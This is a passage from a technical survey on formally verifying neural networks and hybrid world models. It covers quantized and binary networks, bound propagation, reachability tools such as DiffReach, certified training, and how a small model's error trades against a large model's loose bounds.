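| Digits, 0.3 | 94.3% | 97.3% | 66.4% | 80.7% | 0.015 s | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.6% | 61.1% | 26.1% | 45.9% | 0.027 s | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.8% | 40.5% | 18.9% | 20.3% | 0.033 s | 61 s |

Jia and Rinard call the certified accuracy comparable in most cases, but that description is too favorable for the middle two rows. Binary networks did better in some tests of a larger design. For digit changes of up to 0.3, the larger binary network reached 77.6 percent certified accuracy and the ReLU network 59.6 percent, because the ReLU verifier ran out of time on 24 percent of the images.

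The speed comparison is also old, and both verifiers for ReLU networks and certified training have improved a great deal since then. The larger binary network had an accuracy of 47.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 30.5 percent for changes of 2/255, compared with 83.5 and 66.0 percent for Kaulen's standard-width network from the 2026 competition. The designs and time limits differ, but the accuracy gap is still large enough to matter.

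Many SAT solvers also have the advantage of producing a proof that a separate program can check. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) extends both a solver and a formally verified proof checker to handle binary neurons. Users then don't have to trust the solver, which would help with the false proofs that worry the competition's organisers. The paper also covers quantitative questions, such as how many inputs violate a property. If all inputs are equally likely, that count gives the probability of failure.

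Logic-gate networks are even closer to Boolean formulas. They replace multiplication with gates such as AND and OR, and training chooses the gates. A two-input gate needs at most four clauses in the formula, one for each combination of input values, while a binary neuron may have to count hundreds of inputs. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) encodes such networks for a SAT solver and checks fairness and global robustness. Global robustness concerns all inputs rather than small changes to chosen examples, and proofs about a reachable set need this kind of wide check. The paper reports that, on five datasets, the networks were easy to verify and still predicted well.

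A verifier can also turn a Boolean formula into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one variable at a time and merges branches that lead to the same results. The verifier can then answer many questions about the formula in time proportional to the diagram's size, but that size can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### The difficulty of exact answers

Henzinger and colleagues proved that bit-exact verification of quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Quantized networks therefore seem harder to verify than ReLU networks, for which the problem is NP-complete.

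However, the theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary 8-bit network. Its proof uses numbers with 2ᵏ bits, and the problem's description stays short because it gives only the number of bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that PSPACE-hardness requires the bit width as a separate input and a specification that can refer to individual bits. If the network's weights are already stored in the chosen format, verification is NP-complete, whether the specification uses bits or linear constraints. It is in NP because a guessed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, and it is NP-hard because the network can still encode logic puzzles.

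Networks that use several bits per value are still hard to verify in practice. An 8-bit neuron can have 256 output levels, while a ReLU has two linear pieces, so methods based on linear programs lose much of their advantage. Henzinger and colleagues instead translated a 6-bit digit classifier into constraints on its bits. The classifier had 52,650 parameters, which is tiny for image classification. Their solver reached an answer for all 99 test images when each pixel's integer value could change by 1, but for only 54 of 97 when it could change by 4. The median time for the solved digit problems was 5 seconds, down from 2,798 seconds with the best earlier version.

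If a component has very few inputs, the verifier can evaluate every combination of input values instead of using a solver. In an 8-bit version of N, speeds from 24 to 26 metres per second correspond to the integers from 204 to 221, so 18 evaluations give exact bounds on the drag force. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, which a computer can also check one by one. Four inputs have 4.3 billion, and six have about 280 trillion. For one or two inputs, the designer could store a table of the outputs instead of the network.

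### Rounding over many steps

A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two speeds on either side of a step can be as close as we like, but their outputs still differ by the height of the step. A verifier can instead use the Lipschitz constant L of the network without rounding and add an allowance. If the network rounds its final output to the nearest multiple of q, two inputs a distance d apart give outputs that differ by at most

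L · d + q

Later layers can also amplify rounding errors made inside the network. Suppose each of three layers has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and rounding after each layer changes the signal by at most r. The first error can double twice and the second can double once, so the total error is at most 4r + 2r + r = 7r. If every layer has a constant of 1, the total is at most 3r. A built-in Lipschitz bound therefore limits the error from quantization.

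In the rollout bound, rounding adds to the error δ at every time step. For the car, the drag force ranges from 160 to 520 newtons, so adjacent 8-bit levels are 1.4 newtons apart. Suppose the network follows the drag curve exactly, except that it rounds its input and output to the nearest level. Rounding the input can shift the force by up to 1.4 newtons, and rounding the output by another 0.7. Together they change the next speed by at most 0.00014 metres per second, which adds up to less than 0.09 metres per second after a minute.

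The designer shouldn't round the state itself as coarsely. When the car coasts at 24 metres per second, drag slows it by 0.026 metres per second in one step. On the 8-bit scale, the nearest available speed to the result is still 24, so the modelled car would never slow down. If the model rounded down instead, the car would lose 0.118 metres per second per step, over four times too much. A hybrid model can avoid both errors by quantizing only N and storing the speed more precisely.

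### Training 8-bit networks for tight bounds

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so certified training needs a way to give gradient descent a direction to follow. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) uses a common workaround. The method rounds values when it computes the interval bounds, but treats rounding as having a slope of 1 when it computes the gradient.

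Once the network is trained, their verifier checks it using branch and bound with interval bounds. This procedure is complete for a quantized network, because there are finitely many inputs and the bounds are exact once a piece contains only one input. On the digits, splitting reduced the share of undecided images only from 3.51 to 3.47 percent for changes of up to 4, so nearly all the benefit came from training.

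The table gives their results for 8-bit networks. For CIFAR-10, they varied weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training.

| Images | Accuracy | Certified, change of 1 | Certified, change of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, medium weight decay | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
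| CIFAR-10, weak weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

For changes of up to 4, the best earlier results were 53 percent on the digits and 36 percent on the clothing. Those came from smaller networks trained without this method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect. The permitted changes are also small, since 4 on a scale from 0 to 255 is 1.6 percent of the range, while the binary digit classifiers had to withstand changes of 10 or 30 percent.

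On CIFAR-10, the network could be accurate or certifiable, but not both. Larger networks were accurate but not certifiable even on the easier images. Lechner and colleagues attribute this to clipping. During certified training, the ends of a neuron's interval often reach the smallest and largest allowed values, even when its ordinary output stays well between them. Slight changes to the weights then do not change the clipped bounds, so the gradient is zero and training stalls. They suggest adjusting the allowed range to the intervals during training.

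### Eight bits or one in a dynamics model

All these experiments test classifiers. None uses a quantized, binary or logic-gate network in a world model, or measures how the network's bounds grow over repeated steps. Jia and Rinard cite earlier work that used binary networks to model state transitions for planning, so the idea is not new. But the classifier results are weak evidence about a world model's error, because every rounding error in a force carries into the predicted state.

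For the drag curve, an 8-bit output can come within about 0.7 newtons of any force between 160 and 520 newtons. In Jia and Rinard's design, a binary network's last layer adds up its inputs without reducing the sum to 0 or 1, but m neurons that are each 0 or 1, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, can produce at most m + 1 different sums. Matching the piecewise-linear N, which has twelve neurons and an error of 0.63 newtons, therefore takes about 287 neurons in the last hidden layer, however deep the network is. Each SAT query also has only a yes-or-no result, such as whether the force can exceed 431 newtons, so finding each end of the range among 288 possible values takes up to nine queries.

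For a continuous force, 8 bits therefore look far more suitable than one. A binary network seems better suited to deciding which of several equations applies, for example whether a tyre is on ice or dry road. It can switch from one answer to the other between two neighbouring input values, whereas a network with a low Lipschitz bound has to change its output gradually. The hybrid model could then use a separate equation or piecewise-linear network for the force on each surface. The binary network could still put the boundary in the wrong place, and the model would then compute the wrong force for a car near the edge of the ice.

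## Carrying bounds through the whole hybrid model

A verifier can compute exact bounds on a neural component and still get loose bounds on the hybrid model that contains it. The network and the equations usually share inputs, and a verifier that bounds them separately ignores that dependence.

### One step of the car with boxes

Suppose the car's speed lies between 24 and 26 metres per second, and the drive force is 410 newtons, which balances the drag at 25. The verifier gives this range of speeds to the twelve-neuron N, gets back the exact range of forces, 391 to 431 newtons, and puts both ranges into the equation for the next speed:

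next speed = v + (h/m) · (410 − N(v))

The highest result combines a speed of 26 metres per second with a drag of 391 newtons, but the drag at that speed is 431 newtons. The lowest result combines a speed of 24 metres per second with the drag at 26. Neither pair of values can occur together, and interval bound propagation introduces the same kind of error within a network by combining neuron values that cannot occur together.

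In one step, the mistake widens the range for the next speed by only 0.005 metres per second. Over 600 steps, or one minute, the true range narrows from 2 to 0.9 metres per second because fast cars lose more speed to drag than slow ones, but the computed range widens to about 4.4.

### Lines instead of ranges

Between 24 and 26 metres per second, N(v) always lies between 20v − 90 and 20v − 89. If the verifier puts these two lines into the equation instead of the range of forces, it finds that the next speed lies between

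- (1 − 20h/m) · v + 499h/m
- (1 − 20h/m) · v + 500h/m

The two occurrences of v have merged into one, with a coefficient slightly below 1. After 600 steps, the computed range is 0.93 metres per second wide, close to the true width of 0.9.

The most direct way to get this effect is to treat the whole model as one computation graph, as Li and colleagues describe. Additions, sines and ReLUs are all operations in the graph, and the verifier needs only a lower and an upper linear bound for each nonlinear one. For the sine of an angle between 0 and π, the straight line between the end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. For a product xy, where x is at least a and y is at least b, the product (x − a)(y − b) can't be negative, so

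xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

Similar arguments give the upper bounds. The verifier's backward pass can then run through equations and networks alike.

To bound the states over several time steps, the verifier can either extend the graph, which makes it deeper, or put a box around the states after each step, which again loses the dependencies between state variables.

### Taylor models and linear relaxation

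DiffReach, a tool that Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, introduced for robots, keeps linear expressions from one step to the next. It stores a set of states as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. In its simplest form, the polynomial is linear:

state = c + A · z + I

Here c is the centre of the set, z lists the original uncertainties, A is a matrix that gives each state variable's dependence on them, and I is the error interval. Suppose the car's speed starts at 25 + z₁ and its position at z₂, with z₁ and z₂ between −1 and 1. After one step its position is 2.5 + z₂ + 0.1z₁. Speed and position now both depend on z₁, so the set still reflects that faster cars are further ahead. A rotation of the state, like that of the car body on undamped springs, only changes the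 numbers in A. But the error interval I is still a box, so rotation can make it grow, as it did with the earlier box.

Equations and networks can both return expressions of this kind. In one version of the car, the code contains a drag term of 0.35v² and the network supplies the rest of the drag. With v = 25 + z, the coded term is 218.75 + 17.5z + 0.35z². Since z² lies between 0 and 1, this is within 0.2 of 218.9 + 17.5z. Suppose linear relaxation shows that the network's output is within 0.1 of 191.3 + 2.5z. The total drag is then within 0.3 of 410.2 + 20z, and the verifier can put this expression into the equation for the next speed.

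To fit this form, the network's lower and upper bounds must have the same slope. Linear relaxation normally lets the slopes differ. The simplest way to make the bounds parallel is to give each unstable ReLU neuron's lower line the slope of its upper line, by setting α = u/(u − ℓ). This keeps the network's connection to the equations but can loosen the bound on the network itself. For the two-neuron function f, this choice gives [0, 1.5], while α = 1 gives the exact range [0, 1].

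Earlier tools such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach also combined Taylor models with bounds on networks. According to Shen and Chou, such tools typically converted the Taylor model to intervals before bounding the network, which discards the dependencies. DiffReach instead treats the network's input c + A · z + r as a function of z and the error r. It bounds the network linearly in both, and converts only the part that depends on r to an interval.

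Many hand-written equations give a rate of change instead of the next state. DiffReach handles these with Picard iteration, which guesses the state's path over a short time, then integrates the rate of change along that path to get a better guess. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and falls at a rate equal to its own value. If the first guess is that it stays at 1, the second is that it equals 1 − t at time t.

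The tool also has to bound the error in that guess. It starts by assuming that the error stays between −0.01 and 0.01 over the first 0.1 seconds. Integrating the rate of change along 1 − t plus any such error gives a path that differs from 1 − t by −0.001 to 0.006. This new range fits inside the assumed one, so the true path must lie within the new range. At 0.1 seconds, the bound is 0.899 to 0.906 and the true value is 0.905. If the new range had not fitted, the tool would have enlarged the assumed range and tried again.

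DiffReach restricts its polynomials to linear terms and, optionally, products of time with the other variables. The number of coefficients it stores therefore grows as n² for n state variables, whereas including all quadratic terms would make it grow as n³. The coefficient arrays also have a fixed size, so a graphics processor can handle many sets of states at once.

### How wide DiffReach's sets become

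Shen and Chou first tested DiffReach on a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, running it for ten steps from each of 128 random starting sets. DiffReach was about 100 times faster than CROWN, which bounded all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger. But the network had random weights, so this comparison is weak evidence about bounds on a trained model.

Their next test used the known equations of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) instead of a dynamics network. They compared DiffReach with immrax, which uses intervals. In up to 95 percent of runs, numerical overflow made immrax's sets infinitely large. Splitting each starting set into 64 parts still left immrax's bounds very loose. DiffReach gave much tighter bounds in about the same time.

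The two largest tests also appear to have used equations only. In one, six quadrotors with a total of 72 state variables flew apart while spring-like forces pulled them towards the centre of the group. After 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the certified ranges for position were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges covered by 100,000 simulated runs. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the ratio to the true ranges may be smaller. The calculation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor.

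The second large test, a robot arm with ten joints moving in a plane, was harder, although it had only 40 state variables. After 100 steps of 0.01 seconds, the certified ranges for the arm's tip were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the sampled ones. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these factors to 1.53 and 1.44 and raised the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to how loose the bounds are, because looseness also depends on how strongly the variables affect each other.

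Shen and Chou also extended the horizon for the quadrotor to five times its original length. The table gives the median ratio of certified to sampled volume, counting only runs with finite sets:

| Horizon | Learned position model | Full equations with neural controller | Same, starting set split in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 2 times | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| 3 times | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
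| 4 times | 1.89 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| 5 times | 1.89 | 18.6 | 6.24 |

The learned model has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and predicts only the drone's three position coordinates from velocity commands, while the full equations have twelve state variables. If the volume covers all twelve, a ratio of 18.6 means each range is only about 28 percent too wide on average. The larger problem is that 42 percent of the runs with the full equations ended in infinite sets (24 percent with splitting), and the medians leave these runs out.

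### Training on the size of the reachable set

The calculations in DiffReach are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust a network's weights to make its certified bounds tighter. For each training example, Shen and Chou put a small box around the starting state and compute the reachable set at every later step. They add up the widths of these sets over all steps and state variables to get a total V. The training loss is then

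prediction error + λ · log(1 + V)

where λ sets the importance of tight bounds. The logarithm keeps very large sets from dominating the gradient. Training also starts with one-step predictions and lengthens the horizon gradually, because the sets from an untrained network can become enormous over many steps.

Shen and Chou tested this on the quadrotor and on a task in which a cylinder pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The pushing model has five state variables and uses a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons. On both tasks, certified training made the reachable sets much smaller and brought their volumes much closer to those of sampled trajectories. Shen and Chou describe the loss of accuracy as slight and show it in graphs, but give no figures for it in the text. These results suggest that a moderately small network can be accurate and have tight bounds on tasks like these,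 although accuracy on test trajectories doesn't bound the model error.

Like constrained pruning, the penalty can reward a network for becoming less sensitive to its inputs. A model that predicts the same next state for every current state would have a reachable set of zero width. The prediction error in the loss discourages this, but only for situations in the training data.

Shen and Chou then used the sets to plan. Their planner simulates many possible action sequences and penalises those whose reachable sets touch an obstacle or grow too large. When disturbances were large, it succeeded more often than an ordinary planner using a model without certified training. It also ran about ten times a second on a real robot arm, but they did not measure success rates in that demonstration.

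All these guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, so they don't cover a block that tips or sticks when the network predicts that it will slide. The training data for the pushing task came from Pymunk, a physics simulator, so any error in the simulator adds to the network's error on the real arm. Shen and Chou suggest enlarging the sets by a calibrated bound on model error, for instance from conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set a limit that new errors exceed only with a chosen probability. This relies on new situations resembling those in the held-out data, so it would not have protected Delgrange's delivery robot from the forklifts.

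### Safe controllers for very small dynamics networks

A designer can also train the controller to keep the model's reachable set small and leave the dynamics network alone. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, did this for five simulated driving and flying tasks. Every dynamics network has two hidden ReLU layers. The table shows for how many steps α,β-CROWN could prove safety from every starting state, compared with the best of five other reinforcement learning methods:

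| Task | State variables | Neurons per layer | Steps proved | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles by car | 4 | 10 | 50 | 13 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 16 | 15 | 4 |

Their training procedure first aims for a controller that is provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on. At each stage it computes certified bounds on the states and penalises any overlap with an unsafe region. It also keeps a list of starting regions that came close to failing at earlier stages, so that the controller doesn't become unsafe there while learning to handle later steps.

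A single graph of all the steps would soon fill the GPU's memory, so Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into blocks and pass only a box from one block to the next. This discards dependencies, but the controller can learn to keep the boxes small enough for a proof. For lane following over 20 steps, using blocks cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 to 25 seconds.

A single controller often could not be proven safe from every starting state. For the 3D quadrotor, one controller was provably safe for 15 steps from only 74.7 percent of the starting region, so Wu and colleagues trained more controllers for the remaining parts until every starting state had a safe one. Rewards were mostly close to those of the other methods, but in lane following the average was 214, compared with 383 for the best other method.

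The proofs cover short times. Each quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 15 steps are 0.3 seconds and 50 steps are one second. The controllers stayed safe for all 500 steps in simulations from ten million starting states, but this isn't a proof. Wu and colleagues also assume that the dynamics network is the environment, so the proof doesn't cover the difference between a network with 32 hidden neurons and the equations of a 3D quadrotor.

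Two years later, Shen and Chou, who cite this work, used larger dynamics networks, with up to 288 hidden neurons, and passed linear expressions between steps instead of boxes. Their training penalty also acts on the dynamics network, whereas Wu and colleagues keep that network fixed and train only the controller.

### Proofs without a fixed number of steps

Some proofs require the verifier to check only one step, rather than carry bounds through many. To prove that a system settles at a target state, the designer can look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step from a state in some region provably reduces V by at least a fixed fraction and stays in the region, then the system approaches the target from anywhere in that region.

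For the car with a drive force of 410 newtons, V = (v − 25)² works because each step brings the speed slightly closer to 25. But for speeds between 25.5 and 26, V lies between 0.25 and 1 before the step and in almost the same range after it, so computing the two ranges separately and subtracting them doesn't prove that V falls. The verifier has to track how the state after the step depends on the state before it, or split the speed range into very small intervals.

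*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds this splitting into training. In its systems, explicit equations describe the motion, and a network with eight neurons in each hidden layer acts as the controller. The verifier has to bound the equations and the network together, as in a hybrid world model.

Earlier methods trained on individual states that violated the Lyapunov condition. This removes most counterexamples but doesn't make the bounds tight, so verification afterwards can take hours. Shi and colleagues instead cover the region of interest with boxes and compute a certified bound on the worst violation in each. The training loss penalises every box where the bound still allows a violation. After each pass through the data, the software splits each of those boxes in two along the variable that reduces the loss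 most. α,β-CROWN can then start from these boxes instead of splitting the region from scratch.

The table compares this with the best earlier method on two planar quadrotor problems. In the second problem, the controller has only lidar measurements and must estimate the state, which raises the number of variables from six to eight.

| | Earlier: training | Earlier: verification | New: training | New: verification | Growth of proven region |
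|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State known | 8 min | 1.1 h | 1.5 h | 49 s | 16 times |
| State estimated | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

In the first problem, the total time rose slightly because training took much longer, and the main gain was the larger region. In the second, verification would have taken more than 12 hours without the boxes from training.

Even after this growth, the proven region fills only about 1 percent of the volume of states the team examined in the first problem and 0.1 percent in the second. α,β-CROWN examined about 18,000 pieces for a cart-pole with four variables, 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the eight-variable one. The networks are tiny in all three cases, so their size can't explain the increase in pieces. Shi and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it is restricted to systems with few variables,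 and they suggest splitting neurons as well as inputs.

A Lyapunov function also suits only some specifications. It can prove that a drone will hover at a point, but a car in traffic has no single state where it should settle.

### A network in place of the camera

Some controllers receive camera images instead of speeds and positions, so a world model for them has to predict what the camera will show. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method describes the range of possible real-world images mathematically. One solution is to replace the camera with a neural component.

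Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A controller network takes an 8-by-16-pixel image and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. These estimates determine the steering angle. Katz and colleagues trained a generator to produce such images from those two state variables and two further numbers, which represent variations such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Together, the generator and controller form one network with four inputs, compared with 128 for the controller alone. Explicit equations then give the aircraft's next position and heading.

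They restricted the generator's architecture to make it easy to verify. Most verifiers at the time required fully connected networks with piecewise-linear activations, but convolutional networks produce better images. They therefore trained a convolutional generator first and then a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. The smaller network's images closely matched the real ones. When they trained a small network against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, its images showed signs of losing variety.

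They proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre within a few seconds. To estimate how much the generator leaves out, they used a verifier to find the closest image it can produce to each of the 10,000 training images. This is one of the few direct checks on a neural component's error in these studies. But the training images came from a flight simulator and covered a single 200-metre stretch of runway, so the check doesn't measure any further error that images from a real camera might introduce.

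The original proof method passed only ranges from the controller to the equations. It divided the states into a grid of cells and bounded the steering angle for each cell. To bound the next heading, it combined the largest current heading with the largest steering angle. The bounds therefore include the case where an aircraft that points too far right steers further right, even if the controller would always steer it back. The method also enlarged every result to whole grid cells, which loosened the bounds at each step.

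In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced both errors. They added the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, so the verifier bounds the next state directly. They also joined several steps into one larger network before returning to the grid. For the taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175 percent larger than theirs.

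The equations can also make the bounds useless. The aircraft's heading depends on the tangent of the steering angle, which becomes infinite at 90 degrees. If loose bounds on the network allow a 90-degree angle, the bound on the heading is infinite, even though the aircraft never steers anywhere near that sharply. For moderately sized ReLU networks, Cai and colleagues avoid this by computing the network's outputs exactly, along with their relation to the inputs. They then replace the tangent with a straight line plus an allowance for the error.

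They also tested an emergency braking system with 24 times as many image values, and with convolutional and transformer layers. The earlier method couldn't prove a single state safe, while theirs could prove safety for sets of states. These networks are far larger than those in the 2023 competition for verifying neural control systems, which generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers. They have few inputs, like the networks in the competition's cGAN benchmark.

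Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a proof about generated images doesn't guarantee safety with real ones.

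## Weighing a small model's error against a large model's loose bounds

A designer who replaces a large network with a small one usually accepts more model error in return for tighter bounds. The rollout bound expresses both costs in the same unit. If the model has error δ and a provable Lipschitz constant L, and starts in the same state as the real system, then after T steps the two are at most this far apart:

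δ · (Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

In an invented example, a small model and a large model predict the same system. The small one has δ = 0.02 and L = 1.02. The large one predicts each step four times as accurately, with δ = 0.005, but the verifier can only prove L = 1.3.

| Steps | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.104 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| 11 | 0.243 | 0.282 |
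| 20 | 0.486 | 3.15 |
| 50 | 1.69 | 8,299 |

The large model gives the better guarantee for up to 10 steps, and the small model gives the better one from step 11 onwards.

The large model may still predict better at every horizon. If its true L is also 1.02, its error after 20 steps is at most 0.12, a quarter of the small model's limit. But nobody can prove this using the bound L = 1.3.

### What moves the crossover

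Lowering the large model's provable L helps it far more than lowering its error δ. Halving δ to 0.0025 extends its lead from 10 steps to 13, while reducing L from 1.3 to 1.1 extends it to 29.

Splitting the input set can lower L, because each piece can have its own value, but the number of pieces grows steeply with the number of state variables. Better relaxations can lower L without splitting, but they take more computation per piece. A verifier that carries linear expressions from step to step can also give a tighter bound than the formula, which assumes that every step stretches the error in the worst direction.

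Another way is to measure distance differently, so that the model stretches it less. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) automates the search for such a measure. A learning program proposes a measure, and a verifier either certifies that the system contracts under it or returns points for retraining. If the system contracts faster than required, the margin shows how much model error the guarantee can tolerate. The measure can be a neural network, but a fixed measure was enough for a polynomial test system and for the smallest region of a swing model.

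Knowing the environment's own Lipschitz constant would remove the crossover. Asadi and colleagues' theorem allows the smaller of the two constants, so if we know from physics that the real system never stretches distances by a factor of more than 1.02, we can use 1.02 for the large model as well. But we will often lack such a guarantee for the parts of a system that neural components model.

The large model also gives the better guarantee on a drive of any length if the car measures its state exactly every five steps and verifies its next actions again from there, because the bounds then never exceed their five-step values. Measurement error weakens this advantage, since it can grow over five steps by a factor of up to 1.10 in the small model and 3.71 in the large one. If the measurement error is above about 0.023, the small model has the better guarantee even over five steps. The car also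 needs a safe fallback, such as braking, in case it finds no provably safe actions after a measurement.

A controller that corrects deviations can bring the certified L below 1, and the error bound then levels off at δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, the small model's error bound never exceeds 0.2. The large model has the same limit with L = 0.975, so here its bound on L can be much looser than the small model's.

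The comparison treats δ and L as separate choices, but they are linked when L is very low, because a model that stretches distances less than the real system does must make errors somewhere.

### A model error for the whole region

The formula uses δ at every step, so someone has to show that the error stays below δ throughout a region and that the system stays in that region.

If the real system's equations are known, a verifier can prove that a network stays within a tolerance ε of them throughout a region. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) cover the region with boxes. In each box, they replace the equations with a linear function plus an interval that bounds its error. The network verifier Marabou then searches for an input where the network could differ from the equations by more than ε. If Marabou finds none, the software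 certifies the box. If it finds one, the software evaluates the real equations at that point. It reports a counterexample if the difference does exceed ε, and otherwise splits the box and tries again.

For example, between 24 and 26 metres per second, the drag curve 160 + 0.4v² lies between 0 and 0.4 newtons above its tangent at 25. The car's twelve-neuron network N lies between 0 and 1 newton above the same tangent, so the two differ by at most 1 newton. Repeating the calculation with two boxes lowers the proven limit to 0.7 newtons, and using four lowers it to 0.625. The true largest difference on this range is 0.6 newtons.

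Once the verifier has proved that the network's error is at most ε, it can treat that error as a disturbance. The model's next state is then the network's output plus an unknown disturbance of at most ε, and any proof that holds for every such disturbance also holds for the real system.

Mathiesen and colleagues certified two networks for each of six standard test systems. The larger network always had three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The errors are in the rate of change, so for a model that moves in steps of h seconds, the error per step would be roughly h times as large.

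| System | Neurons in small network | Error, small | Time, small | Error, large | Time, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 0.097 | 0.02 s | 0.007 | 0.56 s |
| Jet engine | 26 | 0.039 | 4.35 s | 0.012 | 19.3 s |
| Steam governor | 12 | 0.105 | 0.18 s | 0.060 | 69.5 s |
| Nested exponential | 28 | 0.112 | 0.23 s | 0.040 | 3.9 s |
| Square root | 10 | 0.110 | 0.03 s | 0.030 | 2.1 s |
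| Cube root | 22 | 0.081 | 0.08 s | 0.020 | 11.9 s |

The larger network's proven error is 1.75 to 14 times smaller, so the factor of four in the invented comparison is realistic for systems like these. The ratios are rough because the team chose the tolerances rather than searching for the smallest provable ones. They also didn't measure how much each network amplifies errors, so the table can't show where the crossover would be.

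The method is much faster than its predecessor, which used dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas. With the larger networks, dReal took 459 seconds on the water tank and timed out after an hour on the other five systems. Mathiesen and colleagues also certified a spacecraft model with seven variables in 95 seconds.

Another of their tests shows why an average error is a poor substitute for δ. The network predicts the next 50 states of a two-variable system in one pass. It first encodes the state in a form that each time step multiplies by a fixed matrix. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. The verifier still found two starting states from which the prediction was off by more than 0.1. Both were near a corner of the region, where training data is often sparse.

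The verifier certified the remaining 99.03 percent of the region in under three minutes. A designer could restrict the model to that part, provided that nothing takes the system into the uncertified part. Because this network predicts all 50 states directly, the tolerance of 0.1 covers the whole trajectory without a factor L. But the test system has no actions, and its equations have an exact solution for comparison. A model that must allow for any sequence of 50 actions would need many more inputs.

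Designers can sometimes use a physical law to guarantee that the system stays inside the certified region. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) studies networks that estimate a system's hidden state from measurements. One of its examples is an oscillator that conserves energy, so it always stays within the set of states that have no more than its starting energy. The paper uses α,β-CROWN to certify a worst-case error and a Lipschitz bound over a box around that set, then combines them into one bound on the estimation error.

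### Model error without equations

These proofs need equations, or at least guaranteed limits on what the real system does in each box. People usually use a neural component because neither is available. Measurements can then replace the equations, but only with an assumption about how the system behaves between the measured points.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) assumes a Lipschitz constant for the real system. If every state is within a distance r of some grid point, the error anywhere is at most

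(largest error at a grid point) + r · (real system's constant + network's constant)

Suppose engineers measure the car's drag at every half metre per second, so r is 0.25. If the drag and the network both have a Lipschitz constant of 25, the second term is 12.5 newtons. If the verifier can only prove that the network's constant is at most 400, the term rises to about 106 newtons. A loose Lipschitz bound on a large network can therefore increase the provable δ as well as L, and the large model may lose its advantage even on the first step.

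If both constants are 25, reducing the second term to 1 newton requires a measurement every 0.04 metres per second, or 750 measurements up to 30 metres per second. An equally fine grid over four inputs would require about 316 billion. Sensor noise adds to the error, and the real system's constant is still an assumption, because a wet patch between two grid points can make the force change faster than expected.

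A purely statistical bound, such as one from conformal prediction, avoids the Lipschitz assumption but proves less. If 3,000 randomly chosen test states all have errors below δ, then with 95 percent confidence at most 0.1 percent of states drawn the same way have errors above δ. But a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it favors states where the model is wrongly optimistic and can reach them more often than random sampling would.

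### Small networks as stand-ins

A designer can also keep the large network as a reference and run the safety proof on a small one. If the large model is within 0.005 of reality and the small one is provably within 0.015 of the large model, then the small one is within 0.02 of reality. The proof can then use the small model's lower L.

This is a form of abstraction, which means proving safety for a simpler model that includes every behaviour of the original. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), the best conventional algorithms produce either compact abstractions slowly or large ones quickly, and learning the abstraction avoids this trade-off.

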